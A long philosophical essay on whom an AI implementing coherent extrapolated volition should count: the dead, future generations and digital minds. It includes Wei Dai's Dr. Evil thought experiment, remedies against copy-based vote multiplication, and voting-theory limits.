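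An AI could protect Agnes's grave without extrapolating her volition. It would need to extrapolate only to learn what she would want for the world, and the claim that she can be harmed is weakest for wishes of that kind. That doesn't quite justify ignoring them, because CEV counts living people's wishes for strangers and galaxies whether or not fulfilling those wishes would benefit the people who have them. Designers who count the living's wishes but not Agnes's need another reason, such as the idea that the future belongs to those who will live in it.

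### Wills as ballots

Bengtson (2020), in *Dead People and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that the all-affected principle gives the dead a say because decisions can harm them, as Feinberg and Pitcher argue, or change their legal powers. Steve Jobs received 141 patents after he died, and Bengtson reasons that these gave him new legal powers, so he would have a claim to take part in a later decision about patent law. This legal argument avoids the dispute about well-being but seems weaker, since Jobs could never use the powers and anyone who made money from the patents was alive.

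Bengtson's dissertation, which shares the title *Who Should Decide?* with Valentini's paper, describes two ways the dead might take part. People could state in their wills how they would vote and which issues mattered most to them, and a trustee would cast their votes. Alternatively, a third of a country's legislators could be allowed to delay a bill, or demand a referendum on it, if it seriously conflicted with what dead people had wanted. A will is a poor guide to its writer's views on questions the writer never imagined. An AI could do better by working out what the writer would have thought of them.

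The argument is conditional, so readers who find it absurd to give votes to the dead can conclude instead that something is wrong with the all-affected principle. Bengtson rejects the principle in the dissertation on separate grounds, because its underlying values cannot explain why an affected person must have a say. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice and an Account...*, treat it as a settled moral judgment that democracies should not include the dead. They imagine that most dead people left instructions never to vote for a black candidate. The dead could then outnumber living voters and keep black candidates out of office. The paper also quotes Thomas Jefferson's 1789 remark that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living have the use of it and the dead have no rights over it.

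Jefferson complained that old decisions bind people who had no part in them. An AI that permanently served a fixed list of people now alive would be open to the same complaint once those people had died.

Even if the dead have no vote, there may be limits on how the living can treat them. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen describe a son who publishes his dead father's book but not his dead mother's, because he thinks women shouldn't write. He seems to treat her unjustly, whether or not she has a claim to vote. If the dead have interests, voters can have a duty to consider them, as they can with the interests of animals.

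### A hundred and nine billion people

The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion humans have ever been born. Just under eight billion of them were alive in 2022, so about 109 billion were dead. If everyone who has ever lived had equal weight, the living would have about 7% of the total. People born before 1650 would have 81%, and people born before the year 1 would have 47%.

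These figures are rough. The bureau notes that no demographic data exist for more than 99% of human existence. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) reports failing to reproduce the bureau's method and questions whether early lives were as short as the bureau assumes. Longer lives would mean fewer births and so fewer dead. But even if the number of dead were half the bureau's estimate, the living would have only about 13% of the weight.

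Under the parliamentary model, the living could have less influence over what the world should be like than their share of the members, because they also have their own lives to look after. Suppose living members use half their bargaining power on their own health, homes and families, while dead members use all of theirs on what the world should be like. The living would then have only about 3.5% of the influence on that question (4 out of 113).

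Designers could give each dead person a hundredth of a living person's weight, which would leave the living with 88% of the total weight. That fraction is hard to justify. Doubt about whether the dead have any stake at all could justify it, but only if the doubt were extreme. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that Feinberg and Pitcher were right, and set the weights to match, would still give the dead about 80% of the total.

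### Minds that left no trace

An AI can extrapolate a person's values only if it knows something about that person. Charles Darwin left thousands of letters, but a woman who died in childbirth 20,000 years ago may have left nothing. If the AI included only the dead whose values it could reconstruct well, it would favor recent people over ancient ones, and the literate and powerful over those who worked for them. For example, it would include slaveholders who kept diaries but exclude most of the people they enslaved.

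Such a list might also be short. If ten million dead people left enough evidence, they would have about 0.1% of the weight in a base that also included the living. The living would then have little to fear from the dead, but the case for including the dead would also be weaker, because a supporter who wanted fairness to everyone who ever lived would get a base that left out all but the few who were well documented.

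The AI could instead fill the gaps by modeling typical members of each society from tools, bones and the customs of similar peoples. But it would largely be guessing their opinions about the future, and if it modeled every lost person, its guesses would outweigh the wishes of everyone alive. Many of the dead also never formed opinions. The Population Reference Bureau assumes that life expectancy at birth was only about ten years for most of human history, which would mean that a large share of people died as babies or small children. For them, the AI would face the same difficulties as with Ines, and it would also have no record of their parents.

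### Values from past centuries

The Arbital article suggests that a change of mind counts as progress when it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. A slaveholder who believed that the people he owned were incapable of governing themselves was wrong about a fact, and extrapolation should correct him. An ancient Greek warrior who finds long, safe lives contemptible may not be wrong about any fact. Argument and self-knowledge could still change his mind, but nobody can say in advance that they would.

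If extrapolation brings past and present people to the same values, adding the dead doesn't change the result. If it doesn't, adding them with equal weight gives most of the say over the future to people born before 1650. Some of the values they kept through extrapolation might be terrible, but others might be good ones that the living have lost, such as a sense of duty to ancestors or contentment with little. Extrapolating only living people might never recover those.

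Extrapolating only the living also offers some protection against that loss. They would be extrapolated as if they knew everything the AI knew, including what every surviving text reveals about how earlier people thought, so they could find a forgotten value persuasive and adopt it. This protection is weaker than giving the dead a vote, since the living could also reject the value because of how they grew up. But it lets past values gain influence through their merits rather than through the number of people who once held them.

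### What an AI could do for Agnes

| Option | What happens to Agnes's wishes | Living people's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion | The AI extrapolates all of them and gives her the weight of a living person | about 7% |
| Reduced weight | The AI extrapolates all of them at a hundredth of that weight | 88% |
| Specific wishes only | The AI protects her grave and her bequest and sets aside her hope for a Christian world | 100% |
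| Indirect protection | The AI does whatever extrapolated living people want done for her | 100% |

Giving the dead the same weight as the living treats them as equals, but it also gives them control over the future and relies on evidence of their wishes that mostly no longer exists. Giving them less weight limits their control, but most of the evidence is still missing.

Honoring specific wishes fits the strongest argument that people can be harmed after death, since it covers the things that most plausibly affect how a dead person's life went. It would limit the AI, much like the guaranteed floor for animals. The limit would need exceptions, because dead people have left conflicting instructions about the same land, and some wanted their money to support cruel causes. Enforcing every will forever would also favor people who had property to leave.

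Indirect protection may work better for the dead than for animals, because nearly everyone has lost someone and expects to die. In *A Partnership for the Ages*, Dees defends Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between past, present and future people, and argues that the living have obligations to respect the legacy of the past. Extrapolated people who agreed would want the AI to preserve that legacy. They would probably care more readily about Agnes, because of her descendants or a general respect for graves, than about someone whose people and language have vanished.

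Designers who exclude the dead but let the living add them later should at least make sure that the evidence needed to do so survives. Letters decay, the last people who remember someone die, and a powerful AI could build over a burial ground before anyone had studied it. Instructing the AI to preserve such evidence would burden the living very little and would keep open the choice that the Arbital article leaves to them.

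## Should future people count, and when should the list close?

Agnes will never see the future the AI makes, but people born after the AI starts running will spend their whole lives in that future. They may also greatly outnumber the people alive today. About 132 million babies are born each year. If that continued for a thousand years and everyone had equal weight, the eight billion people now alive would have about 6% of the total weight. After a million years, they would have about 0.006%.

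Yudkowsky expected trillions or more future lives, but still based CEV on "those billions now in existence". He thought living people carry the "seed complexity" from which later minds will grow, so at least some of the key decisions are rightfully theirs, though later generations could rethink them. Parents could say much the same about their children, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how those children will live as adults. A stronger reason to start with the living is that designers can't know who future people will be until they know what the AI will do.

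### Parfit's depletion case

In the 1980s Derek Parfit showed how much present choices determine who will exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a case in which a community uses up certain resources instead of conserving them. For two centuries people live slightly better than they would have with conservation, and then much worse. Suppose one of these later people, Nell, has a hard life that is still worth living.

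Using up the resources seems wrong, and Nell seems to be one of the victims. But she grew from one particular egg and sperm, and if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Different couples would meet under each policy, as with the choice between settling Mars and building cities in the oceans, so after two centuries probably nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. Conservation would not have given Nell a better life, because she would never have been born. This is called the non-identity problem. A choice can seem wrong because of how future people will live, even though it makes none of them worse off.

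One response is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, so what matters is how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. But at least some theories of this kind imply what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. Designers who counted future people's welfare instead of giving them votes would have to take a side in this dispute.

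### "Everyone who will exist"

Giving votes to everyone who will exist isn't yet a defined instruction, though it sounds more neutral, because two different lists of people may both satisfy it. Mara's generation on Mars might choose the plan that leads to its own existence, and Otto's generation in the ocean cities might choose the plan that leads to theirs.

If the two generations' tastes are reversed, no list matches the generation that would result. Suppose people on Mars would grow up longing for the sea, and people in the ocean cities would long for dry land. A base containing Mara's generation would choose the oceans, so Otto's generation would exist instead, while a base containing Otto's would choose Mars and lead to Mara's. Yudkowsky had noticed a related problem, which is that CEV depends on what people will value, but its own output is one of the main forces shaping the future.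 He was still looking for an order of evaluation that would avoid infinite recursion.

Designers could avoid this circularity by including everyone who would exist if the AI did nothing. That list is definite in principle, but it could be terrible. The Arbital article discusses whether an AI could simply predict what people will think in a thousand years, and points out that without its help they might by then have accidentally "blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains. Humanity might also have died out, leaving nobody to add. Also, once the AI acted, most of the people it had consulted would never exist.

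Another option is to include everyone who could exist. Readers discussed this in 2010 in the comments on Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*. One objection was that the AI would need a definition of "human" that picked out human minds from all possible minds. If the designers included every mind similar to a typical one, they could get whatever result they liked by choosing a different mind as typical. If they used the average of living humans, anyone who changed the population would change the average too. Another reader suggested that every possible mind has a counterpart with exactly opposite wishes, in which case the wishes might all cancel out.

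### Three rules for membership

Designers who want a workable instruction have three main options:

- **Snapshot:** the base contains everyone alive on a fixed date, and later people join only if its members admit them.
- **Updating:** at any moment, the AI serves everyone who exists at that moment, so people join when they come into existence.
- **Expected population:** the AI chooses whichever action would best satisfy everyone it expects to exist after that action.

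The expected-population rule avoids the circularity. For each possible action, the AI can work out who would exist afterward and how satisfied they would be, and compare the results. Moret wants future beings in the base but rejects this rule because an AI could score well by choosing whom it has to satisfy.

Suppose the AI could either give eight billion people 60% of what they want, or ignore them and create a trillion digital minds that want only for a certain light to stay on. Leaving the light on would satisfy all of these minds completely. Even if the humans got nothing, average satisfaction would rise from 60% to about 99%, and total satisfaction would rise too. This would be true even if nobody alive beforehand had wanted these minds to exist.

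Moret prefers the updating rule. Under this rule, minds that don't yet exist have no influence on the decision to create them, so the AI gains nothing by creating ones that are easy to please. It creates new minds only if existing members want them, and those members know that newcomers will share control. He thinks they would be wise enough not to fill the base with minds whose wishes nobody else values.

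Moret also relies on the updating rule to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, since any victims would join the base and oppose the suffering. But this works only if their wishes carry enough weight to change what the AI does.

### Letting members choose their successors

Moret's argument shows why the AI wouldn't create easily satisfied minds on its own initiative, but it doesn't rule out members asking for them. Suppose 55 of 100 members belong to a movement that wants to settle every star system, and the other 45 oppose it. Under majority vote, the movement's members could use their understanding of the rule to exploit it, by having the AI create 100 new people who shared their goal. The movement would then have 155 of 200 votes, or about 78%, and could win later decisions that needed a three-quarters majority.

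Requiring broad agreement would let the 45 block this plan. But members might broadly agree that people should be free to have as many children as they like. Each side could then grow by having large families, and neither could safely stop while the other continued. Well-informed members might see this danger and agree on a limit, which the AI could enforce. They would have less reason to agree if one side expected to outgrow the other.

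Members who care about the distant future have a further motive. If they want star systems to stay wild forever, for example, they must worry that later members will vote to settle them. The surest protection is to have no successors, or to have successors raised or designed to agree with them. Such successors might be very easy to satisfy, because they would want whatever their makers had arranged.

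The successors might have no grounds to complain about it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses people whose lives are worth living but unavoidably flawed, because the only alternatives were to create someone else or no one. A person designed to be content with a narrow life is in that position. Nobody deprived her of a freer life, since a freer person would have been someone else.

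Even well-meaning members might bind their descendants. Yudkowsky guesses that whatever replaces CEV will include a bill of rights, which might apply to every later system even if people changed their minds. He declines to write one himself because he expects at least three of any ten rights he chose to be wrong. His extrapolated contemporaries should make fewer mistakes, but their descendants would have to live with any they made.

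The updating rule also gives newcomers a say only in what remains undecided. If the AI made most of its irreversible choices in its first year, someone born in 2150 would have little left to vote on. The rule is more valuable if the AI leaves large decisions open for later members.

A permanent snapshot removes the motive to create voters after the date, but moves it to the period before.

### Gaining weight before a snapshot

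Suppose everyone learns that the AI will start in 25 years and that the base will be all humans then alive. A group with 10% of the world's population encourages large families and grows by 3% a year, while the rest of the population stays level. For every 100 people alive today, the group will grow from 10 to 10 × 1.03²⁵, or about 20.9, and the rest will still number 90. The group's share will then be 20.9/110.9, or about 19%.

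That growth rate is high but possible, since Niger's population has grown faster. The group would still need about 74 years to reach a majority, so births are a slow way to win outright. Births matter more under a parliamentary rule, where doubling a group's share nearly doubles its bargaining power.

Counting only adults would weaken the incentive. If death rates were the same everywhere, the group would make up about 12% of adults on the launch date, because only children born in the first seven years would have turned 18. The incentive also depends on how the AI extrapolates children. Large families gain votes for the parents' values if it extrapolates the adults the children would become when raised by their own parents, but most of that advantage disappears if it assumes a random upbringing, as in one of the methods for counting Ines.

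If the group keeps growing, a two-year delay raises its share by almost another percentage point, so its members have a reason to slow the project and its rivals have a reason to rush it. Timing also matters to individuals, because around 170,000 people die each day. A dying man might press developers to skip a month of safety tests so that he could be counted.

Violence would raise the group's share much faster than births. If the group killed half of everyone else, it would have 10 out of every 55 people, or about 18%. One participant in the 2010 discussion warned that if the list were a snapshot taken when the AI starts, a group could game it through genocide. A group could also leave its rivals alive but keep them off the list, for example by controlling the census or forming a coalition that narrows the base before launch.

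Changing people's values could achieve the same result without adding or removing anyone. If the group persuaded one in ten of the other 90 people to share its values, it would have the support of 19 out of 100, as much as 25 years of growth would give it. Extrapolation should undo conversions that depend on lies or fear of punishment. It may not undo values that schools instilled in early childhood, especially if their holders would want to keep them. Fixing the list earlier protects against this only if the AI also extrapolates people as they were on that date.

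### Secret dates, old censuses and innocent children

The table applies several remedies to the group that grows by 3% a year.

| Rule | The group's share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot at launch | 19% | Rewards growth, delay and violence |
| Secret date within the 25 years | Between 10% and 19% | Outsiders can't check why the designers chose it |
| Date drawn by lot from the 25 years | 14% on average | Leaves out people born after the date drawn |
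| Snapshot backdated to the start | 10% | Leaves out everyone under 25 |
| Everyone alive at launch, with group weights from the old census | 10% | A member of the group counts for less than half as much as an outsider |
| Reduced weight for births meant to gain votes | Between 10% and 19% | Children lose weight because of their parents' motives |

A secret date stops most people from planning around it, but the designers would know it and could choose one that suited them. A reader of Dai's post suggested running CEV in secret and telling the public afterward, then admitted that he would distrust any organization that did this. A public lottery is easier to trust, particularly if officials draw the date once it is too late for anyone to respond. The lottery would still leave the group with an expected gain of about four percentage points, down from about nine.

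Backdating the cutoff is more effective, because nobody can manipulate a past population. One suggestion in the 2010 discussion was to use the date when CEV was first proposed, which was 2004. That would now exclude nearly three billion people born since then, who did nothing wrong and will probably live longest under the AI. People could also dispute the choice of year. Another participant asked why it was fair to favor groups that had many children between 1900 and 2000, and how far back designers ought to go.

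More than a billion people who were alive in 2004 have since died. Limiting the base to survivors would still give people a reason to kill their rivals. Including everyone who was alive on the snapshot date would remove that incentive, but the AI would have to extrapolate the values of people who have since died, often from poor evidence. Designers could reduce this problem by recording people's values on the snapshot date, though they would then need detailed information about billions of people before the AI existed.

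Setting each group's weight from an old census would still let everyone alive at launch take part. The group in the example would still have 10% of the weight, shared among twice as many people. If half of its rivals were killed, the survivors would keep the other 90%. A group's weight would have no living holders only if the whole group were destroyed, and the AI could then reserve that weight for the values its members had held.

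However, fixed weights would penalize ordinary population growth as if it were cheating. Africa has about 19% of the world's population and may have about 26% by 2050, mainly because its population is young. If designers kept today's regional weights until then, a person in Africa would count for about two-thirds as much as a person elsewhere. Someone would also have to sort everyone into groups by region, religion or ancestry. Families of mixed background would not fit neatly into these groups, and governments would fight over the categories.

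The commenter Gunnar_Zarncke proposed ignoring only changes in population that people make on purpose. Another commenter, Jiro, replied that nobody would add a couple of million people to the base to represent the Carthaginians whom Rome wiped out. Gunnar_Zarncke answered that Rome hadn't been trying to influence CEV, and that societies stop holding very old crimes against the descendants of those who committed them. That limits the rule to deliberate attempts to influence CEV, but the AI would still have to judge why people had children. A couple might want a third child partly because they love children, partly because their church encourages large families, and partly because they have heard that the child will get a vote.

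Gunnar_Zarncke also compared membership to an inheritance. An heir who murders another heir usually loses his own share, and a child born after a relative's death may have to share what her parents inherited. Designers could likewise reduce murderers' weight, which seems fair if the AI can identify them. They could also make children share their parents' weight. This would remove the reward for large families without examining anyone's motives, but an only child would then count for more than a child with five siblings.

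### How far the living can be trusted

Later people might not need votes of their own if members of a snapshot would look after them. Living people have stronger reasons to look after later people than to protect pigs or aliens. Many have children, and most of the projects they care about will need somebody to continue them. If the AI greatly extends human lives, living people will also share the world with the people they leave out. In a rich enough future, giving every newcomer a good life might take only a small share of their resources.

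This protection depends partly on how idealized members respond to Nell. If they conclude an act is wrong only when it makes somebody worse off, they may see little reason to avoid leaving later generations with lives barely worth living. Members who think the quality of future lives matters, whoever lives them, would be more generous. Designers who close the list rely on extrapolation to favor the more generous view.

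New generations also bring new values. Yudkowsky imagines that Americans from 1800 could see the country in 2000. Abolitionists would be glad that slavery was gone, but even most of them would be disgusted by interracial marriage. Extrapolation should let people from 1800 overcome such reactions, but attitudes also change as people die and others grow up with different experiences. A permanent snapshot would lose that source of change and depend on extrapolation to replace it.

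Some democracies have given future generations official representatives, with mixed results. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could demand information and ask for time to review bills. After his term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, partly because some members thought the office interfered with their work. Hungary elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and merged the office into a general ombudsman's office in 2012. Wales still has the commissioner's office it created under a 2015 law. The commissioner publicly opposed a new motorway that the Welsh government canceled in 2019, but she could not veto it, and the government also cited the cost as a reason for canceling it.

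These cases suggest that voters and politicians care about later people enough to create such offices, but may withdraw the protection when it becomes inconvenient. Extrapolated members should be less shortsighted than politicians facing an election. But the Israeli and Hungarian parliaments could restore what they had abolished, while an AI might make mistakes that nobody could reverse.

A Japanese experiment suggests that representatives of future people can influence decisions even without a veto. In workshops in the town of Yahaba, some residents discussed its future as themselves, while others imagined living there in 2060. When the two groups negotiated a joint plan, more than half of the measures they agreed on came from the residents speaking for 2060. The workshops were small, and those residents could only imagine what future people would want.

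An AI could give future people a few delegates with a fixed share of the weight, like the trustees for animals. Nobody could enlarge that share by having more children or by creating minds that were easy to please. The delegates wouldn't know who would be born, so they could press only for what nearly all people born later would want, such as protection from misery, a fair share of resources and the power to change rules made before they were born.

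## Should digital minds count, and how can copies be kept from multiplying votes?

Some of the people who join the world after the AI starts may be digital minds. Anyone with enough hardware could copy a digital mind in seconds, so the worry about families growing to gain votes applies far more strongly to copies. But excluding every digital mind from the base might leave out beings who differ very little from its members.

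### Mira on a computer

Suppose Mira, a retired teacher, is dying, and doctors scan her brain and run a detailed emulation of it. The emulation remembers her pupils, misses her garden and has her views about the future. Bostrom and Shulman think that an accurate enough emulation would be conscious, and that a patient could survive as one, much as people survive comas. An AI could extrapolate the emulation's values at least as easily as those of Mira's neighbors, because the emulation is already in a form computers can read.

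Two of their principles support including her. The first is that two beings that function alike and have the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The second is that such beings also have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came to exist, so the case extends to AI systems that engineers build from scratch. If such a system had experiences, wishes, and opinions about distant galaxies, it would give an AI more to extrapolate than six-month-old Ines does.

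The political theorists Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg asked in 2022 whether AI systems could belong to a democratic electorate. They argued that a system must be a moral patient, an agent, or both, in addition to being affected or bound by the electorate's decisions. A thermostat, for example, wouldn't qualify for a vote on a heating law that affects it, because it is neither a moral patient nor an agent.

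Digital minds may also need protection more than most outsiders do. An owner could create, imprison or delete one inside a private computer without anyone else noticing. Bostrom and Shulman add that an AI could abuse minds within its own thinking, which they call "mind crime". Extrapolating people's volitions carries this risk, because an AI might do it by running detailed models of them. If those models were conscious, the AI would create a huge population of digital minds before it knew what anyone wanted.

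### Which systems qualify

Nobody can yet say which systems are moral patients. In one survey, experts gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, 65% that someone will create one by 2100, and 20% that one will exist by 2030.

Bostrom and Shulman write that many popular theories allow for some existing AI systems to have a slight degree of awareness and moral status. They imagine an AI that learns from rewards and penalties while controlling a virtual animal. If it were penalized for damage to the animal's body, the AI would learn to cradle a hurt limb, plan ahead to avoid injury, and seek out virtual painkillers. Biologists treat such behavior as evidence of pain in real animals. The AI might feel pain too, or the behavior might be unreliable evidence outside biology.

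Asking a system whether it has feelings doesn't settle the question. A language model trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any, and its developer can train it to claim or deny feelings. Giving less weight to systems that might not have feelings helps only if there are few of them, because, as with ants, many small weights can add up to a large total.

### Minds that want what their makers want

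A company could choose a digital mind's values almost completely, with far more control than parents have over their children's values. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any given cause, society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

Extrapolation offers little protection here. It can free Fred of his hatred because part of him rejects that hatred. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers might build minds without such conflicts, which would spare them guilt and frustration. An AI extrapolating their values would then have nothing to correct. If a company built a million minds that sincerely wanted its founder to rule, those minds might want it even more clearly after a thousand years of reflection.

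Shulman and Bostrom also think people could use this power well, by designing new minds to support the rights of existing humans. They compare this to protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly or the British royal family. They admit that genetically engineering children to hold chosen opinions would trouble many people, but a programmer has no natural default to leave in place and must give a new mind some values.

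That may justify giving a mind friendly values, but not counting its vote as independent support for the arrangement. If designers build a billion minds to agree with them and then extrapolate those minds' values, they are mostly counting their own opinions a billion times. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn that consent does not reliably protect a mind engineered to consent.

### Dr. Evil's archive

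Wei Dai turned the problem into a short story in *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*. In 2045, the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked when Dai was writing, is about to win a long race against Dr. Evil. Its AI is in final testing and will carry out CEV in a week. Dr. Evil has learned to scan and emulate brains, but his emulations run too slowly to help him catch up.

He then realizes that he may not need to catch up. CEV gives all humans equal weight, and an upload of a human surely counts as human, so he could outvote everyone else by making a trillion copies of himself. He has room for only a few hundred uncompressed copies, but identical copies compress extremely well because a computer can store one and record how many times to repeat it. He worries that the AI might count identical copies as one person, so he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive.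 The copies still have nearly everything in common, so they compress well enough for a trillion to just fit.

If eight billion other people are alive, they have 8 billion of the 1,008 billion votes, or about 0.8%. Dr. Evil has harmed nobody and told no lies, and he may have run most of the copies only for the length of their one new experience.

Commenters looked for reasons why the plan would fail. dclayh pointed out that each copy would want to rule the others, so their ambitions might cancel out. JoshuaZ replied that this wouldn't help if the copies all wanted a Dr. Evil to rule, no matter which one, or wanted to destroy the world. Another suggestion was that the AI should commit to deleting anyone's mass-produced copies, to discourage people from making them. Dai asked whose wishes this policy would serve, since the copies would already hold 99% of the weight when the AI began. Scott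 Alexander conceded that the policy would not work retroactively.

JGWeissman proposed extrapolating the values of a small group of moral philosophers to decide how to weight everyone else's. Someone would still have to choose the philosophers, so torekp suggested asking everybody what weighting would be fair, assuming the copies would honestly admit that they didn't care about fairness. Vladimir Nesov imagined a copy that would sincerely say yes when asked whether Dr. Evil's rule was fair to others.

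Someone could also multiply their votes without meaning to. A commenter imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and splits himself into trillions of branches, each testing one hypothesis, intending to merge them once he has an answer. If the AI decided whom to count while he was still split, he would accidentally gain control of the future. A rule against deliberate vote-gathering would not apply to him.

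Dai did not think a patch would be enough. He suspected the mistake was preference utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences. Another reader, wuwei, objected that CEV is not a moral theory, though it might lead people to adopt one. Dai answered that CEV and preference utilitarianism share two rules that Dr. Evil exploits. Both give people what they want instead of what is good for them, and both give each individual equal weight when wants conflict.

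The problem in his examples isn't limited to preferences. Carl Shulman noted that it also arises when counting happiness, and in any method that counts people. If designers had the AI maximize pleasure, Dr. Evil could store a trillion minds that enjoyed obeying him. Mitchell Porter argued, more radically, that the AI should work out principles from how humans make decisions in general. It wouldn't need to examine every brain, so extra copies would add almost nothing. But if people's idealized values differ, the AI still needs a method for deciding between them, and its designers must either count the people on each side or justify not counting them.

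### Equal votes at digital speed

Honest digital minds could cause a similar upheaval just by reproducing. If 1,000 of them doubled their numbers every month, they would exceed eight billion in 23 months. Shulman and Bostrom note that under ordinary democratic principles such a majority could take control of property and welfare payments. An equal basic income would fall below what a human needs to live on, because the population could grow until each share barely covered a digital mind's electricity.

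They suggest a compromise in which digital minds that benefit very efficiently from resources get 99.99% of them and humans get 0.01%. This would be almost as good for total welfare as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might also find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich.

Resources and votes don't have to go together. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom blur the difference between one being with an exceptional claim and many beings with ordinary claims. The designers of a base could give a mind that benefits enormously from resources plenty of them and still only one vote. But limiting the total vote of a trillion ordinary minds, each with a normal claim, means giving each of them less of a vote than a human gets.

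### Testing the remedies on Mira's descendants

The simplest remedy is to leave out every upload. Blueberry, one of Dai's readers, would start with adults who had not been uploaded, duplicated or conceived with technological help, and let their extrapolated volitions add others later. That would exclude millions of people conceived through IVF, who pose no threat. It would also exclude Mira because she survived as an upload.

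Less drastic rules need to stop Dr. Evil without mistreating people who copy themselves for innocent reasons. Suppose the emulated Mira makes a million copies for non-political reasons, and each lives separately for fifty subjective years. They take up different work, fall in love with different people, and come to disagree about the future as much as a million strangers would.

| Rule | Dr. Evil's trillion stored copies | Mira's million descendants | Who could complain |
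|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per individual | 99% of the weight | A million votes | Everyone who doesn't copy |
| One vote per original | One vote, shared with Dr. Evil | One vote among them all | Copies who have grown apart |
| One vote per distinct set of values | Little more than one vote | Depends on how finely the AI sorts values | People who agree with many others |
| Votes by computing power | None until someone runs them | A million at human speed, a billion at 1,000 times that speed | Slow minds and poor ones |
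| Permission to copy | None without a permit | A million with permits | Copies made illegally |
| Waiting period | None until it ends | A million once it ends | Minds with short lives |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest making people share their voting power with any duplicates they create. Dr. Evil would gain nothing under this rule, since his trillion copies would share a single vote. The rule is also reasonable for copies a day old, who are still almost the same person. But Mira's descendants would each have a millionth of a vote after fifty years of separate life, and 900,000 of them together would count for less than one newborn baby. The AI could let copies gain weight as they grew apart, but anyone willing to wait could still multiply votes.

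The rule is also hard to apply to AI systems that have no human original. A company could train a million systems from different random starting points and claim that each was an original. Designers could prevent this by making the company's owners share their votes with every system they built, but then a system's influence would depend on how many others its owners had made.

Counting each distinct mind once would stop exact copies from adding votes, but a strict version of this rule would still count copies of Dr. Evil separately if each had unique experiences. A looser version would discount similar minds. One commenter proposed grouping minds so that a cluster of Dr. Evils counted as slightly more than one. Blueberry's formula gives the first mind with a particular goal one vote, the second a tenth of a vote, the third a hundredth, and so on, so their total never exceeds 10/9.

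The formula would destroy majority rule if it were applied to everyone. If five billion people wanted peace and one wanted war, peace would lead by about a ninth of a vote. Tiiba compared this to an election with one vote per party, in which a tiny group of cranks would have nearly as much influence as the Democrats. PhilGoetz thought that measuring similarity by information would give insane people great weight and might reduce each major religion to a single person. Identical twins would also have less say than other siblings, which would be difficult to explain to them.

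Weighting minds by their computing power would at least stop anyone from gaining by splitting. A commenter illustrated the danger with three people sharing a pie. One of them, Zaire, splits into two people, so each of the four gets a quarter. He then merges again and owns half the pie. If shares depended on computing power, his two halves would together get the same share he would have had undivided.

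Blueberry considered a similar rule based on hours of experience. If Dr. Evil had lived for 300,000 hours, a copy with one extra hour would count as 1/300,000 of a person. Blueberry rejected this rule, believing that ten trillion such copies could overwhelm humanity, but they would count as only about 33 million people. The trillion copies in the story would count as about 3.3 million, or 0.04% of the total.

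Both rules therefore work well against a cheap archive but badly against somebody rich, who can run more minds for longer. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company could run up to ten billion AI workers in 2030. At that upper figure, weighting the base by computing power would give the company more influence than all of humanity. Using each mind's future computing power would also be circular, because the AI would be deciding how long to run the minds whose wishes it was supposed to follow.

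Requiring permission to copy a digital mind is the remedy closest to existing law. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would probably issue permits, or require parents to set aside enough money to support each child. Applying the same limits to digital minds would not single them out unfairly. But a financial requirement would favor the rich, and whoever issued permits could shape the electorate by approving only allies.

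Dr. Evil would also ignore any permit requirement. To catch him, inspectors would need to look inside any computer large enough to hold his archive. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that searches private hardware, reports only whether it has found a crime, and forgets everything else. They would also allow limits on the political power of illegal copies, to remove the motive for making them. Such limits may be necessary, but they would penalize copies who had no part in the crime.

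A waiting period treats newcomers more equally, since every new mind could eventually qualify. Its effect depends on whether designers measure it in calendar time or in the mind's own time. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would live through eighteen years in less than a week, so a wait measured in its own time would cause little delay. Eighteen calendar years would feel to it like 18,000. Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners might routinely delete old digital minds to make room for better ones, so many might die before qualifying. If the AI extrapolates its base only once, a waiting period has the same effect as an earlier snapshot date.

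None of these rules is fair to everyone in both cases. Sharing one vote works best soon after copying, and full votes become more reasonable as copies diverge, especially if their number is limited. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* doubts that such rules will last, because Bostrom and Shulman adapt human rights to a world where the idea of an individual may no longer make sense. If minds routinely split and merged, "one vote per original" might have no clear meaning. But the AI in Dai's story starts when nearly everyone is still an ordinary human, so designers could use the rule for a first list even if it later stopped making sense.

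### What voting theory rules out

Websites that hold votes have a smaller version of this problem, because one visitor can vote under several names. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) looked for rules under which nobody ever gains by casting extra votes or by failing to vote. He also required the rules to treat all options alike, a condition called neutrality.

Only one family of rules meets all three conditions. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins. If anyone disagrees, the rule flips a fair coin to choose between them.

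These rules almost ignore what people want. Suppose eight billion people want to keep the night sky dark and one person wants orbiting lights. The lights have a 50% chance of going up, the same as if opinion were evenly divided. With three options, even if everyone ranks A above B above C, the best rule in the family still chooses B a third of the time, because it sometimes draws B and C without considering A.

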